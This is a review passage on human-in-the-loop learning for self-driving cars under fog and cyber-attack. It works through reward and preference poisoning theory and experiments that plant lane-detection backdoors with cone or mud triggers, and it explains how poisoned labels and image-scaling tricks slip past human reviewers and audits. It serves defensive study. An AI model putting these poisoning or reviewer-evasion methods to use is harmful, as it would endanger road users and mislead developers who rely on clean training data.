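# Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning in Vehicles Under Bad Conditions and Cyber-Attack

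## How people teach and supervise driving systems, and where this can go wrong

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is machine learning in which people supply labels, demonstrations, corrections or preferences, or supervise the system while it runs. In road vehicles the term covers very different jobs. An office worker draws boxes around cyclists in photographs, a test driver grabs the wheel, and a remote operator watches a video feed and tells a stranded car which way to go round a skip. Carmakers involve people because no one can write rules for every street, and because even a very large set of recorded driving leaves out most of the odd situations a car will eventually meet.

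The people who teach and supervise driving systems deal with the same weather as the machine and often work from the same camera images. Fog, snow, glare or dirt on a lens (degraded sensing) can impair the car's perception, the human judgement that should correct it, and the data used to train the next version of the software. An attack, meaning deliberate interference meant to make the system fail, can do the same.

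### What the system learns

An automated driving system takes in camera images, usually with measurements from radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and converts them into steering, throttle and braking. The learned rule for this conversion is called the policy. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. It is a neural network with about 140 million parameters that takes input from seven cameras and lidar. Ten times a second, it produces 32 candidate paths for the next six seconds and selects one. The car drives only the first stretch of that path before the network plans again.

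The simplest way to get a policy is to train it to copy recorded human driving, which engineers call imitation learning. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries things out and a training program adjusts it towards whatever earns more reward. A reward is just a number that a formula attaches to what happened. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use a compact one for each moment *t* of a simulated scene:

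r_t = −d_t − c_t

Here d_t is the distance between the car and the path that an expert drove, and c_t is 30 if the car's outline overlaps another vehicle's and 0 otherwise. The program adds up the formula's values over two seconds, giving later moments slightly less weight. It trains the policy only to raise this total, so anything the formula leaves out is unprotected.

Many reinforcement learners also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Each entry records the sensor readings, the car's action, the reward that followed and the next situation. The training program draws entries from the buffer repeatedly, and it can draw some more often than others. The method in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives human demonstrations priority, so one human correction can shape the policy many times. This makes efficient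 use of a good correction, but it also amplifies the effect of a bad one.

### Four roles for people

The oldest human role is labelling. People mark what is in an image (pedestrian, lorry, kerb), and a perception network learns to reproduce the marks. A fleet records far more than anyone could label, so developers often use active learning, which is explained in the survey *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* (Emami, Almeida and colleagues, 2024). A model trained on the existing labels selects the unlabelled examples on which its output is least certain, and a person labels them. The model is then retrained with the new labels, usually in batches because retraining after every label takes too much computation. The method assumes that the person labels correctly, but Emami and colleagues point out that annotators tire and lose concentration, and that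 some examples are hard for both people and models. A foggy image is likely to be hard for both, since the poor visibility that makes the model uncertain also makes the image difficult for the annotator to label.

People also teach by driving. They can record demonstrations in advance, or sit in the car while the policy drives and take control when it errs. Taking control is called a takeover, and a takeover that is recorded and used for training is called an intervention. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), 40 people guided a learning agent this way in a driving simulator. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) reports the same idea on a real vehicle. The human took over frequently during the first 10,000 training steps and less often up to 40,000. Takeovers became more frequent again at around 50,000 steps,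 when the experimenters added pedestrians, cyclists and other cars, but by 80,000 the vehicle completed its route without help. The policy can also become better than its teacher. In the field tests of *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the expert typically stopped abruptly when another vehicle cut in, but over nine rounds of driving and retraining, the policy learned to steer around behind it.

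The falling takeover rate in those experiments probably did reflect progress, but the rate also falls when a supervisor stops paying attention. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that fewer interventions are not an improvement if failures increase.

A third group of people judges the driving without ever touching the controls. In preference learning, a person watches two stretches of driving and picks the better one, and a program works out a reward that agrees with many such picks. In reward shaping, designers keep their own reward formula and add a term based on human feedback. Fox and Ludvig (2024), in *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models*, collected judgements from 124 participants about how a simulated car behaved at a pedestrian crossing, adjusted the reward, retrained the model and asked again. The judgements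 became much more favourable at first. Corrupted preferences are a serious problem in principle, because they change the goal of the training, and the policy may then perform very well on the wrong goal.

The last role is supervision on the road, by either a driver behind the wheel or a remote operator connected over a network. In remote assistance, the operator advises the vehicle, which keeps control of its own motion, while in remote driving the operator steers, accelerates and brakes. Both drivers and remote operators have seconds to act, whereas an annotator has minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which an automated vehicle drove into an overturned truck on a highway. Preliminary studies suggested that the cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an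 overexposed patch. The brief adds that the drivers in this crash and a similar one in the United States may have relied so heavily on the automation that they could not retake control in time.

These roles overlap. When a driver brakes to correct the system, the driver is supervising it, and the record of that braking can later be used to train it.

### A foggy junction, step by step

Suppose a self-driving car, with a driver in the seat, has to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction in thick fog. The fog weakens the lidar returns and washes out the camera image, and the policy plans a path into what looks like a gap. The driver sees headlights, brakes and takes the wheel.

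In a fleet like the one Ren and colleagues describe, the car saves a recording of the 30 seconds before a takeover and the 30 seconds after it. The recording holds the sensor data, the paths the policy planned and what the driver did. At the company, a program throws out recordings with missing sensor data or breaks in the vehicle's track. Ren and colleagues kept 11,162 recordings after this step, about four million frames. To label the events, they treat the six seconds before any takeover as suspect driving, with no human annotation, while Gao and colleagues attach a written instruction to the moments before and after the takeover, such as an order to stop now to avoid a collision. The policy trains on the labelled recordings, and the manufacturer can send the new version to its cars over the air.

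Fog or an attacker can change the outcome at every one of these steps.

| Step | What fog can do | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Hide the oncoming car, or create a false gap | Feed a sensor a false signal, or alter an object at the roadside |
| Takeover | Hide the hazard from the driver too, who brakes late or for nothing | Block or forge the warning; seize a remote operator's session |
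| Storage | Leave gaps in the data, so that the filter discards the event | Insert, alter or delete recordings on their way to the manufacturer |
| Labelling | Leave the annotator guessing at a grey frame | Supply false labels, or fill the queue with chosen examples |
| Retraining | Pass the driver's late reaction on to the policy | Plant a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
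| Update | Carry a bad lesson from one misty valley to cars everywhere | Reach every car that installs the new version |

The late reaction is the best documented of these, at least in ordinary conditions. Ren and colleagues found that drivers often intervene too late, or when the policy's plan was fine. When they trained the policy to imitate the recordings, its success rate on 587 difficult scenes rose from 70.87% to 75.30%, but at cut-ins it fell from 86.94% to 84.90%. They then made copies of each human correction, shifted to begin between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier, added variations on the policy's own plans, and trained a second network to rank these candidates. Where a candidate clearly beat the recorded driving in the six seconds before a takeover, the policy learned from the candidate instead. Overall success rose to 81.60%. At unprotected left turns, the manoeuvre in this example,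 success rose from 42.55% to 63.83% with imitation and to 72.34% with the second method.

A fair part of the value of a human correction therefore depends on cleaning it up afterwards. The scenes were computer reconstructions of real drives, in which the other traffic followed its recorded course without reacting. Ren and colleagues sorted the results by manoeuvre rather than by weather, so the results do not measure how much worse the timing problem gets in fog.

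The filter that removes recordings with missing sensor data from such pipelines is sensible, but it could also remove the events in which weather blinded a sensor. Training programs also tend to give takeovers extra weight. Gao and colleagues draw a fifth of their training samples from takeover data, while their original dataset holds about 3.1 million frames. If the takeover dataset is much smaller than the original, as it normally would be, one corrupted takeover does far more harm than one corrupted frame of routine driving.

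The records a company keeps also matter. *Physical AI* lists what a useful record should include: which stretches the machine drove and which the human drove, what triggered the takeover, what action the policy proposed, what action the vehicle carried out, and how it ended. It also distinguishes between withdrawing to stay safe and demonstrating how to finish the task. For example, the driver who brakes to a halt at the foggy junction shows that this turn was a bad idea but doesn't show how to make it.

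Some developers prefer to remove people from the later steps. After every disengagement, *DTCCL* (2025), a scheme for autonomous buses, automatically generates variations of the event in the cloud and updates the policy without human supervision. The scheme improved planning performance by 48.6% over plain retraining, but it also removes the person who might have looked at the recording and noticed something wrong.

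### Why an attack is not just very bad weather

In *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) sort the causes of strange sensor data into four groups: a faulty vehicle component, a healthy sensor that cannot cope with its surroundings, a faulty or badly designed sensor, and a cyber-attack, which is the only premeditated cause. They define diagnosis as finding a function that maps a symptom to its source, and they stress that the symptom alone is often not enough because different sources can produce the same one. For example, a grey camera image could be caused by fog, condensation inside the housing or a film that somebody sprayed on the lens.

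The groups do differ in their statistics. Write *w* for a set of conditions at the junction, P(w) for how often those conditions occur and L(w) for the harm that the policy does in them. Under natural weather the expected harm is an average:

E[L] = Σ P(w) · L(w)

An attacker who can bring about any condition in some set A picks the worst one, so the harm is

max L(w), over all w in A

A driving policy's failure rate in natural conditions can be very different from its failure rate under attack. Suppose the policy fails in one rare pattern of fog and headlights that occurs once in 10,000 foggy approaches. If a test fleet completes 10,000 independent foggy approaches without a failure, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound is useful for judging the risk from weather, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who has found the pattern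 and can reproduce it with a lamp, because he can cause the failure every time.

Backup sensors have the same problem. If two sensors each fail once in 100 approaches and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 approaches. Fog degrades both sensors at once, so their failures are no longer independent, and an attacker can cause the same effect deliberately. Similarly, careless labelling errors in training data partly cancel out because they bias the model in different directions, whereas someone poisoning the data makes all the errors bias it in the same direction.

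Faults fall between the randomness of weather and the intent of an attack. Engineers can estimate fault rates from wear, heat and manufacturing quality, but a misaligned camera makes the same mistake every day, and more data from that camera will not average it out. Weather doesn't affect each car independently, since one fog bank can cover every car in a valley, and an attacker can wait for fog.

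The set A limits the attacker's advantage. A threat model describes what a particular attacker wants, knows and can reach. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to stop the system from working, make it work wrongly or extract private data. The summary published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists these goals as availability, integrity and privacy.

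A claim that a system "resists attack" means little unless it specifies the attacker, because a defence against one kind of attacker may do nothing against another. An attacker standing at the junction can change only what the car's sensors pick up. Deceiving a finished model in this way is called evasion, and JRC researchers did it with a sticker that made a sign-recognition system classify a stop sign as the end of a speed limit. Another attacker may never go near the junction but have access to the channel between the cars and the manufacturer. JRC warns that such a person could slip corrupted data into training, which is called poisoning, and that over-the-air updates could then spread the altered model on a large scale.

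### Is the person a safeguard or a target?

Vempaty, Kailkhura and Varshney (2018) argued in *Human-Machine Inference Networks for Smart Decision Making* that autonomy leaves vehicles quite vulnerable to cyber-attack, and proposed keeping a human in the loop as a solution. They also asked for measures of safety that account for how people make decisions while an attack is making the vehicle malfunction, which seems to acknowledge that the solution might not always work.

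Emami and colleagues also see people both as a defense against attacks and as needing protection from them. In their survey's passage on reinforcement learning, they write that human-in-the-loop learning "can make the models more robust against adversarial attacks", because people involved in development can spot anomalies and make adjustments that automated checks would miss. In the passage on security, they say that operators need protection from malicious tampering, and that the link between operator and vehicle needs encryption and two-way authentication because an attacker might hijack the session. They also call for rigorous testing and validation to prevent failures and exploits.

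The survey presents no experiments to support either view. For the claim about robustness, it cites another survey, on interactive reinforcement learning, and a paper about generating secret keys for platoons of vehicles. The claim may still be right, but it remains a hypothesis.

Some people may act as a safeguard while others give attackers another way in. Much probably depends on whether the person has any information that the attacker has not touched. A driver looking through the windscreen has some, though less in fog. A remote operator who sees only the car's camera feed and an annotator who gets a single recorded frame have almost none. If people are mainly a safeguard, adding them should measurably reduce the damage from poisoned data and false sensor signals. If they are mainly another way in, attacks on the labels, the takeovers or the operator's screen should do at least as much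 damage as attacks on the machine alone.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every attacker and dataset that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but a real car may not fit those assumptions. In experiments on recorded data, researchers can corrupt a known share of the labels and measure the damage exactly. However, the recording does not change in response to the system's steering, so it is hard to tell which steering errors would have caused a crash.

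Simulation deals with that, because the policy's choices change what happens next and crashes harm no one. Its weakness is that the human may be simulated too. Gao and colleagues, like *TakeAD* (2025), use a rule-based program called PDM-Lite in place of a human expert. In Gao and colleagues' work, the program reads the true state of the simulated world directly, so fog and false sensor signals don't affect it, and it doesn't get bored as a person can. Emami and colleagues themselves note that results with simulated humans can differ from results with real ones.

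Physical tests with real sensors can establish that an effect exists outside software, usually for a few sensor models at a few distances. Studies with people measure things a simulated expert cannot show, such as how late a driver brakes or whether an operator notices a doctored picture. Most of the dangerous studies use driving simulators, where participants know that nobody will get hurt. Protocol analysis examines the rules for exchanging messages between car and operator. It can prove that a specified attacker cannot forge a message, provided that the software follows the rules, but this does not prevent a genuine operator from making a bad decision. Field records come from real cars, people and weather, and are the best guide to how often things go wrong. However, rare failures leave few records, and a successful attack may leave none. Field records also lack a matched comparison, such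 as the same drive through a junction without fog.

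## Mathematical results on learning from corrupted human feedback

A policy cannot train on human preferences until a program turns them into a reward. Most of the theory does this with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each stretch of driving a total reward R. The probability that a person prefers stretch A to stretch B is then the logistic function of the difference:

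P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The training program adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. It can only learn differences between rewards, because adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities.

The model is a simplification even when everyone answers honestly. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) cites evidence that it can conflict with real human preferences when rewards are sparse. If two clips stop short of the goal, they earn the same total reward, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one, even if one clip moved towards the goal and the other moved away. Driving has many such cases. If only collisions reduce the reward, a car that creeps up to a foggy junction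 and a car that races towards it score the same until one of them hits something.

### Four labels in a thousand

Suppose people compare yielding to oncoming traffic with pressing on, and prefer yielding 80% of the time. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of yielding.

A corruption budget is the amount of feedback an attacker may change, often stated as a share ε of the total. Its effect depends heavily on whether the labels are changed at random or chosen by an attacker. If 80% of labels favour yielding and tired annotators flip each label with probability q, the share favouring yielding becomes 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q. An attacker can reduce this share further with the same number of changes by changing only the answers that favour yielding.

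| Change to 1,000 labels | Share favouring yielding | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| Random flips of 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| Random flips of 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| Random flips of 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Targeted flips of 30% | 50% | 0 |

Random flips weaken the preference but reverse it only when they affect more than half the labels. Targeted flips can reverse it when they affect just one label more than 30% of the total.

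Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 comparisons concern fog, split 8 to 2 in favour of yielding, and that the system learns its fog preference from those ten alone. If an attacker flips four of the eight labels that favour yielding, the split becomes 4 to 6 and the learned gap falls from 1.39 to about −0.41, so the car now favours continuing over yielding in fog. The attacker has changed 0.4% of the data, and the overall share favouring yielding has moved from 80% to 79.6%, too small a change to notice. If four labels were drawn at random from the 1,000, all four would be among those eight about once in 590 million draws.

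An attacker therefore needs to corrupt only a few labels to poison what a model learns about a rare condition. The number needed depends on how many comparisons concern that condition, and hardly at all on the size of the whole dataset. Adding 100,000 clear-weather comparisons would leave the number at four, while adding 90 honest fog comparisons with the same split would raise it to 31.

This makes robustness percentages hard to interpret for driving. Vatsa and colleagues report that their method still performed well on robot-manipulation tasks when 30% of the preference labels were corrupted. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how the method would perform with four well-chosen corrupted labels about a situation it rarely encounters.

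The example's weak point is its assumption that the system learns about fog only from fog comparisons. If the reward instead has a single term for yielding in all weather, the 990 other comparisons far outweigh the four false ones, but the reward can't represent a preference for extra caution in fog. A neural network probably falls between these extremes, and it is hard to tell where without poisoning some data and retraining the network.

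### When false rewards are cheap

The same trade-off appears in a theorem about attackers who alter the reward directly. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear decision processes, in which the reward and the probabilities of what happens next are both weighted sums of a list of features. The attacker knows the whole process, watches every step of training and can change each reward before the learner receives it. He wants the learner to adopt a policy he has chosen, and the paper measures his effort as the sum of the sizes of all his changes.

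Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a process attackable if an attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly all training episodes while this cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They reduce the question to one optimisation problem, which considers all altered rewards that leave the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged and keep the weights within a size limit. The solution is the altered reward that makes those actions beat every alternative by the largest margin in every situation the target policy reaches. The process is attackable if and only if that margin is positive.

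The attack works because the attacker has to corrupt feedback only when the learner departs from the target policy. Many learning algorithms are proven to choose inferior actions less and less often, so once the target policy looks best, the learner departs from it less often and the total corruption levels off. If the margin is zero or negative, the total corruption must grow in proportion to the length of training, at least against one standard algorithm.

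The theorem applies to a one-step version of the foggy junction. Suppose an attacker wants the car to wait in clear weather, as it should, but to press on in fog. If the features describe waiting in the same way in both kinds of weather, the attacker can't lower the reward for waiting in fog without also lowering it in clear weather, where he must leave it unchanged. A separate feature for waiting in fog lets the car learn special caution there, but it also lets the attacker remove that caution by lowering the reward for waiting in fog and changing nothing else.

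The experiments used linear approximations of three standard control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. The attacker succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in cases the theorem predicted were vulnerable. In cases predicted to be robust, the attack failed 88% to 95% of the time, depending on the task and the measure of failure. The predictions were good but not perfect, as one would expect when the linear model was itself learned.

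For a driving developer, the more awkward finding is that the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another, because the program learned different features each time. A "robust" result therefore applies only to one learned representation, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say it may not carry over to the original non-linear environment. "Robust" also means only that an attack would require extensive tampering with the rewards, which someone who controls the entire reward channel could still do.

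The assumptions fit some driving systems better than others. A company that trains a policy in an outsider's simulator receives numeric rewards that the outsider could alter, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an untrusted simulator as their practical example. A fleet that learns from interventions may have no such rewards. Attackers will also seldom know the whole process. The paper includes an attack for those who don't, but its guarantee holds only under further conditions, and when its test fails, a different attack might still work.

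### How much of the road the data cover

Defenders want a proven limit on how much damage a given amount of corrupted feedback can do. Such limits depend on coverage, which is roughly how well the data represent the situations and choices that matter.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, prove limits for several agents that learn from one fixed dataset, as cars sharing a junction might. Their attacker can read the entire dataset and change a share ε of the samples in any way, altering both the recorded driving and the preferences. They measure the damage by summing how much each agent could gain by switching to its best alternative while the others kept their behaviour unchanged.

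If the data cover every direction in the feature space, the damage grows almost in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage, the proven limit on the damage grows with √ε. For the 0.4% in the fog example, ε is 0.004 and √ε is about 0.063, which is about 16 times larger. Under the weaker limit, a developer has to cut corruption to a quarter to halve the error from corruption. Nika and colleagues point out that earlier work found the same √ε rate for single agents, so the presence of other agents doesn't cause it. Nobody yet knows whether a better rate is possible under weak coverage.

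The stronger result also requires the coverage of the rewards to be at least 5ε. In a one-step version of the fog example, if fog comparisons differ by one unit on a fog feature and the other 99% of comparisons don't differ on it, coverage in that direction is 0.01. The largest permitted ε is then 0.002, or two labels in 1,000. Changing two fog labels would leave the preference at 6 to 4 in the right direction, and changing four would reverse it. The guarantee therefore covers only half as many changed labels as a reversal takes, and the limit is lower for anything rarer than fog.

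Even two labels is too high a figure, because the theorem also requires a dataset whose size grows with 1/ε². For an ε of 0.002, that is 250,000 comparisons, before accounting for the number of features or the length of the drive.

Nika and colleagues concede that full coverage is "rarely possible in practice". Their weaker condition requires data on one stable pattern of joint behaviour and on every way a single participant could depart from it. At a foggy junction, those departures include pulling out in front of an oncoming lorry, which test fleets try hard to avoid. People could compare simulated clips of it instead, but they would then be judging simulated fog.

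The limits are also very loose over driving timescales. The limit for full coverage contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A policy that plans ten times a second makes 60 decisions in six seconds, and e^60 is about 10^26. The corresponding factor in the weaker result is 60^2.5, or about 28,000, which still makes the limit too loose to predict what a car will do. The theorems are useful for understanding how damage scales with corruption and coverage, but a developer can't use them to determine how many bad labels are safe.

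### Training for the worst drives

If 1% of drives are in fog, a car that fails in fog but handles the other 99% perfectly still gets a good average score. A developer can instead train the policy for conditional value-at-risk, which is its average result over the worst share α of drives (the worst 5% if α is 0.05).

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, work out what this does to the damage from false preferences. In each of K episodes, a person compares the new drive with a fixed reference drive. An attacker sees the honest answer and may flip it, up to C times in all. Ni and Lai's method keeps the regret, meaning the total shortfall from the best policy by the same worst-case measure, to roughly

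(d/κ) · √(K/α) + (d/κ) · C/α

Here d is the number of reward features and κ is the smallest slope of the preference curve over the reward gaps that can occur. The first term comes from ordinary noise and the second from the attacker. Moving from the plain average (α = 1) to the worst 5% (α = 0.05) multiplies the noise term by about 4.5 and the attacker's term by 20. Each bad drive has more weight in the worst-5% average, which also increases the effect of false feedback about it.

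By this formula, the attacker matters more than noise above about √(αK) flips, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 episodes, this is 100 flips when training for the average and about 22 when training for the worst 5%. These figures come from an upper limit, so the real sensitivity could be lower. Still, a cautious objective, which is desirable for a car, seems to need cleaner feedback than an ordinary one.

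The defence gives less weight to comparisons for which the reward model's uncertainty is still high. The program sets the weight before it receives the answer, so that no single flipped answer can change the reward much. This should weaken an attack on the fog labels, but it should also slow down learning from honest fog labels, because the model's uncertainty about fog is high early in training.

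Ni and Lai tested the method on a small synthetic problem with two decision steps, nine possible controllers and four outcomes. With 20 flips in 6,000 episodes and α at 0.2, its total regret was between about 2,600 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,370 to 5,500 for a version without the weighting. A method that ignored corruption could score better than both, but its uncertainty estimates became wrong as the flips increased. At 80 flips, the true reward fell outside its stated range in every trial.

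Several assumptions are difficult to meet on the road. The developer must know an upper limit on the number of flips, which victims of an attack rarely know. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The record of what the car did and what happened next must be clean, which rules out an attacker who also feeds the sensors false signals and, arguably, thick fog. Each drive must also start from the same situation as the reference drive. This is possible in a simulator, but conditions at a real junction never repeat exactly.

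### Which raters to believe

Developers could also ask more people. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) show how much this helps in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In their model, M sources each judge every episode. Each source may depart from the ideal judgement, but its departures in probability must total at most ω over all K episodes. Their method has a regret of about √(K/M) + ω, again ignoring constants and logarithms, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

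With 10,000 episodes and four raters, the noise term is 50. A hundred raters would reduce it to 10 but would not change ω. If ω is also 50, the extra 96 raters cut the total only from 100 to 60, and no number of raters could bring it below 50. Pooling all the answers as if they were unbiased can be far worse, because the regret can then reach the order of ω√K, which is 5,000 here.

Shi and colleagues use a driving example in which passengers, safety engineers and other experts may weigh safety, comfort and courtesy differently. The example is realistic, but it doesn't fit their assumption well. A rater whose taste for comfort shifts each judgement by 10 percentage points uses up a budget of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes, and the total keeps growing for as long as the rater works. For the average error to shrink towards zero, each rater's average departure has to shrink too, but people's tastes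 don't usually fade over time. The model also treats the raters' random errors as independent, but raters who all watch the same grey video might well make the same mistake.

An attacker who targets only fog uses little of this budget. If the attacker shifts the preference for yielding from 80% to 20% in the 100 foggy episodes out of 10,000, ω is only 60. The regret bound stays small because it sums over all the episodes, most of which went well, even though the vehicle has learned to prefer not yielding in fog.

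Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, try to work out which raters are at fault. They add one number to the Bradley-Terry model, a trust value α_k for each rater k (unrelated to the α of the worst drives):

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α_k(R(A) − R(B)))

The program learns a trust value for each rater together with the reward. If the value is positive, the program accepts the rater's answers, and if it is near zero, the program ignores them. If it is negative, the program reverses them, because a rater who always lies is as informative as one who never does. The data must show who gave each answer, but several people don't need to judge the same pair.

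Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit two explanations equally well, one in which most raters are honest and one in which most are lying and the driving they prefer is bad. More data of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity. Hosseini and colleagues prove that when the raters' comparisons overlap enough, it is the only ambiguity that matters.

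Their program picks a story by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in every rater, so the majority sets the initial direction. In simulations, it chose correctly in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, and wrongly in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three adversaries. Across mixtures of ten raters, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, and near chance when the two groups were equal in size. When the initial reward was large and random instead of zero, it chose correctly in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversary.

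The method also helped simulated robots learn. It reached about 85% success on a task of sweeping an object into a target when one of the four raters was an adversary, compared with 100% for a learner given the true reward. A standard method that treated all raters as equally reliable stayed near zero. All the raters were simulated, and none of the tasks involved driving. The proof doesn't cover these robot tests because it requires raters to judge some of the same clips, and here they judged separate sets.

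The assumption that most annotators are reliable is reasonable if an attacker bribes one in ten of them, but poor if the attacker breaks into the labelling software they all use.

The larger difficulty for driving is that the program gives each rater a single trust value for all conditions. When a simulated adversary lied only some of the time, the program gave it a value near zero or slightly positive and did not reverse its answers. A rater who is honest about 990 clear-weather comparisons and lies about ten foggy ones would probably earn almost full trust, and the false answers would enter the reward uncorrected. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work. To catch such a rater, a developer would need other people's answers to the same foggy comparisons and would have to think of checking those comparisons separately.

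## Experiments with poisoned labels and demonstrations

Developers of driving software often buy annotations from outside companies. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested what a dishonest supplier could do. They used the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public highway dataset. They inserted two traffic cones in a particular arrangement into 20 to 100 of these images and redrew a lane line in each so that it led the wrong way, then trained four kinds of lane detector on the altered dataset.

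The cones triggered a backdoor. Han and colleagues measured the angle between the lane's actual direction and the direction the detector would have sent the car. On 50 clean images, the poisoned detectors were wrong by an average of 0.5 to 2.8 degrees, much like unpoisoned ones. Adding the cones to the same scenes raised the average error to between 16 and 26 degrees. A car that stayed 23 degrees off course would be nearly 8 metres to one side after driving 20 metres.

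Poisoning 20 images (0.55% of the training set) did almost as much damage as poisoning 100. For one detector, the error was 22.3 degrees with 20 poisoned images and 24.6 degrees with 100. This fits the theoretical point that an attacker needs enough examples of one rare situation rather than a large share of the data.

### Would a reviewer have noticed?

Han and colleagues accept that a person could recognise the redrawn lines, so this version works only if nobody checks the images by hand. Checking a small sample can easily miss the poisoned images. If 20 of the 3,626 images are poisoned, a random check of 100 has about a 43% chance of including at least one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 500 images. Companies also test annotators by mixing in audit items with known answers. These would not help much either, because an annotator who lies only when the cones are present would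 pass every audit item without cones.

The other version of the attack also gets past a careful reviewer. The reviewer sees an ordinary road with correct lane lines and no cones. When the training software shrinks the image to the size the network needs, it becomes an image of a different road, with cones, and the label is wrong for it. With 100 left-turn and 100 right-turn images, this attack produced average errors of 21 to 35 degrees. In a road test, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees.

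The attacker has to know which shrinking method the developer uses, or prepare images for each of the common ones. Han and colleagues tried a filter meant to undo this tampering, but it did not remove the trigger. They point out that a defender could recognise the poisoned images by inspecting them after shrinking, although annotation companies normally check the originals. Inspecting a sample of the shrunken images that the network receives seems like an easy precaution.

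### Mud on the road

Cones in an odd arrangement might still attract attention. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead used an image generator to add a small patch of mud to the road in the images. They poisoned 10% of the training images in TuSimple and in CULane, a harder dataset of city driving with about 88,000 training images. The false labels removed the lanes, shifted them sideways by 60 pixels or, on CULane only, rotated them by 9 degrees. For shifted and rotated lanes, they measured success as the share of lane points that the detector placed within 20 pixels of the attacker's target. For removed lanes, they used the share that disappeared.

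| Detector | CULane: clean accuracy, before and after poisoning | CULane: attack success | TuSimple: clean accuracy, before and after poisoning | TuSimple: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% → 74.2% | 76.4% | 96.8% → 95.7% | 90.8% |
| ADNet | 85.5% → 82.4% | 66.5% | 96.9% → 96.6% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 69.8% → 68.8% | 70.7% | 93.8% → 92.3% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 79.0% → 77.4% | 73.4% | 96.8% → 96.7% | 95.4% |

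A developer could easily mistake most of these drops in accuracy for ordinary variation between training runs, though ADNet's three-point drop on CULane might look suspicious. The success rates on CULane may make the attack look slightly more effective than it is, because a detector with 75% accuracy would probably have missed some of the "removed" lanes without the attack.

An attack's success also depends heavily on the dataset. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) introduced BadLANE, an earlier mud-based attack, and reported an average 25% improvement in success rate over previous methods. When Liao and colleagues retested BadLANE on LaneATT, it succeeded 90% of the time on TuSimple but only 55% on CULane.

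Liao and colleagues photographed real cones on closed roads by day and night, and the attack succeeded on 57% of 100 images. When they used software to add rain, blur or occlusion to the photographs, the success rate fell to between 45% and 49%. Bad weather may therefore weaken a visual trigger without disabling it, although simulated rain on a photograph is a weak substitute for driving in rain.

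They tested stealth with software, not human reviewers. A forensic program flagged under 3% of their poisoned CULane images, compared with 59% of BadLANE's. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, found something odd in only 3% of the mud images and 6% of the cone images. However, realistic mud doesn't hide a false label, because anyone who overlays the labels on a clear image can see a line 60 pixels away from the paint. Fog would make false labels harder to catch, since a reviewer who sees a foggy road with no lanes labeled may reasonably assume that the annotator couldn't see any.

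Repairing the trained detector worked poorly. Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned LaneATT on clean data for 50 passes, which reduced the success of the sideways-shift attack only from 74% to 64%. They also tried pruning, which removes parts of the network that might store the backdoor. Removing 400 of the 512 units in one layer cut the attack's success to 16%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 21%, which makes the detector useless. Han and colleagues had also found that pruning couldn't remove their backdoors without ruining the detector.

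### Backdoors in a finished model

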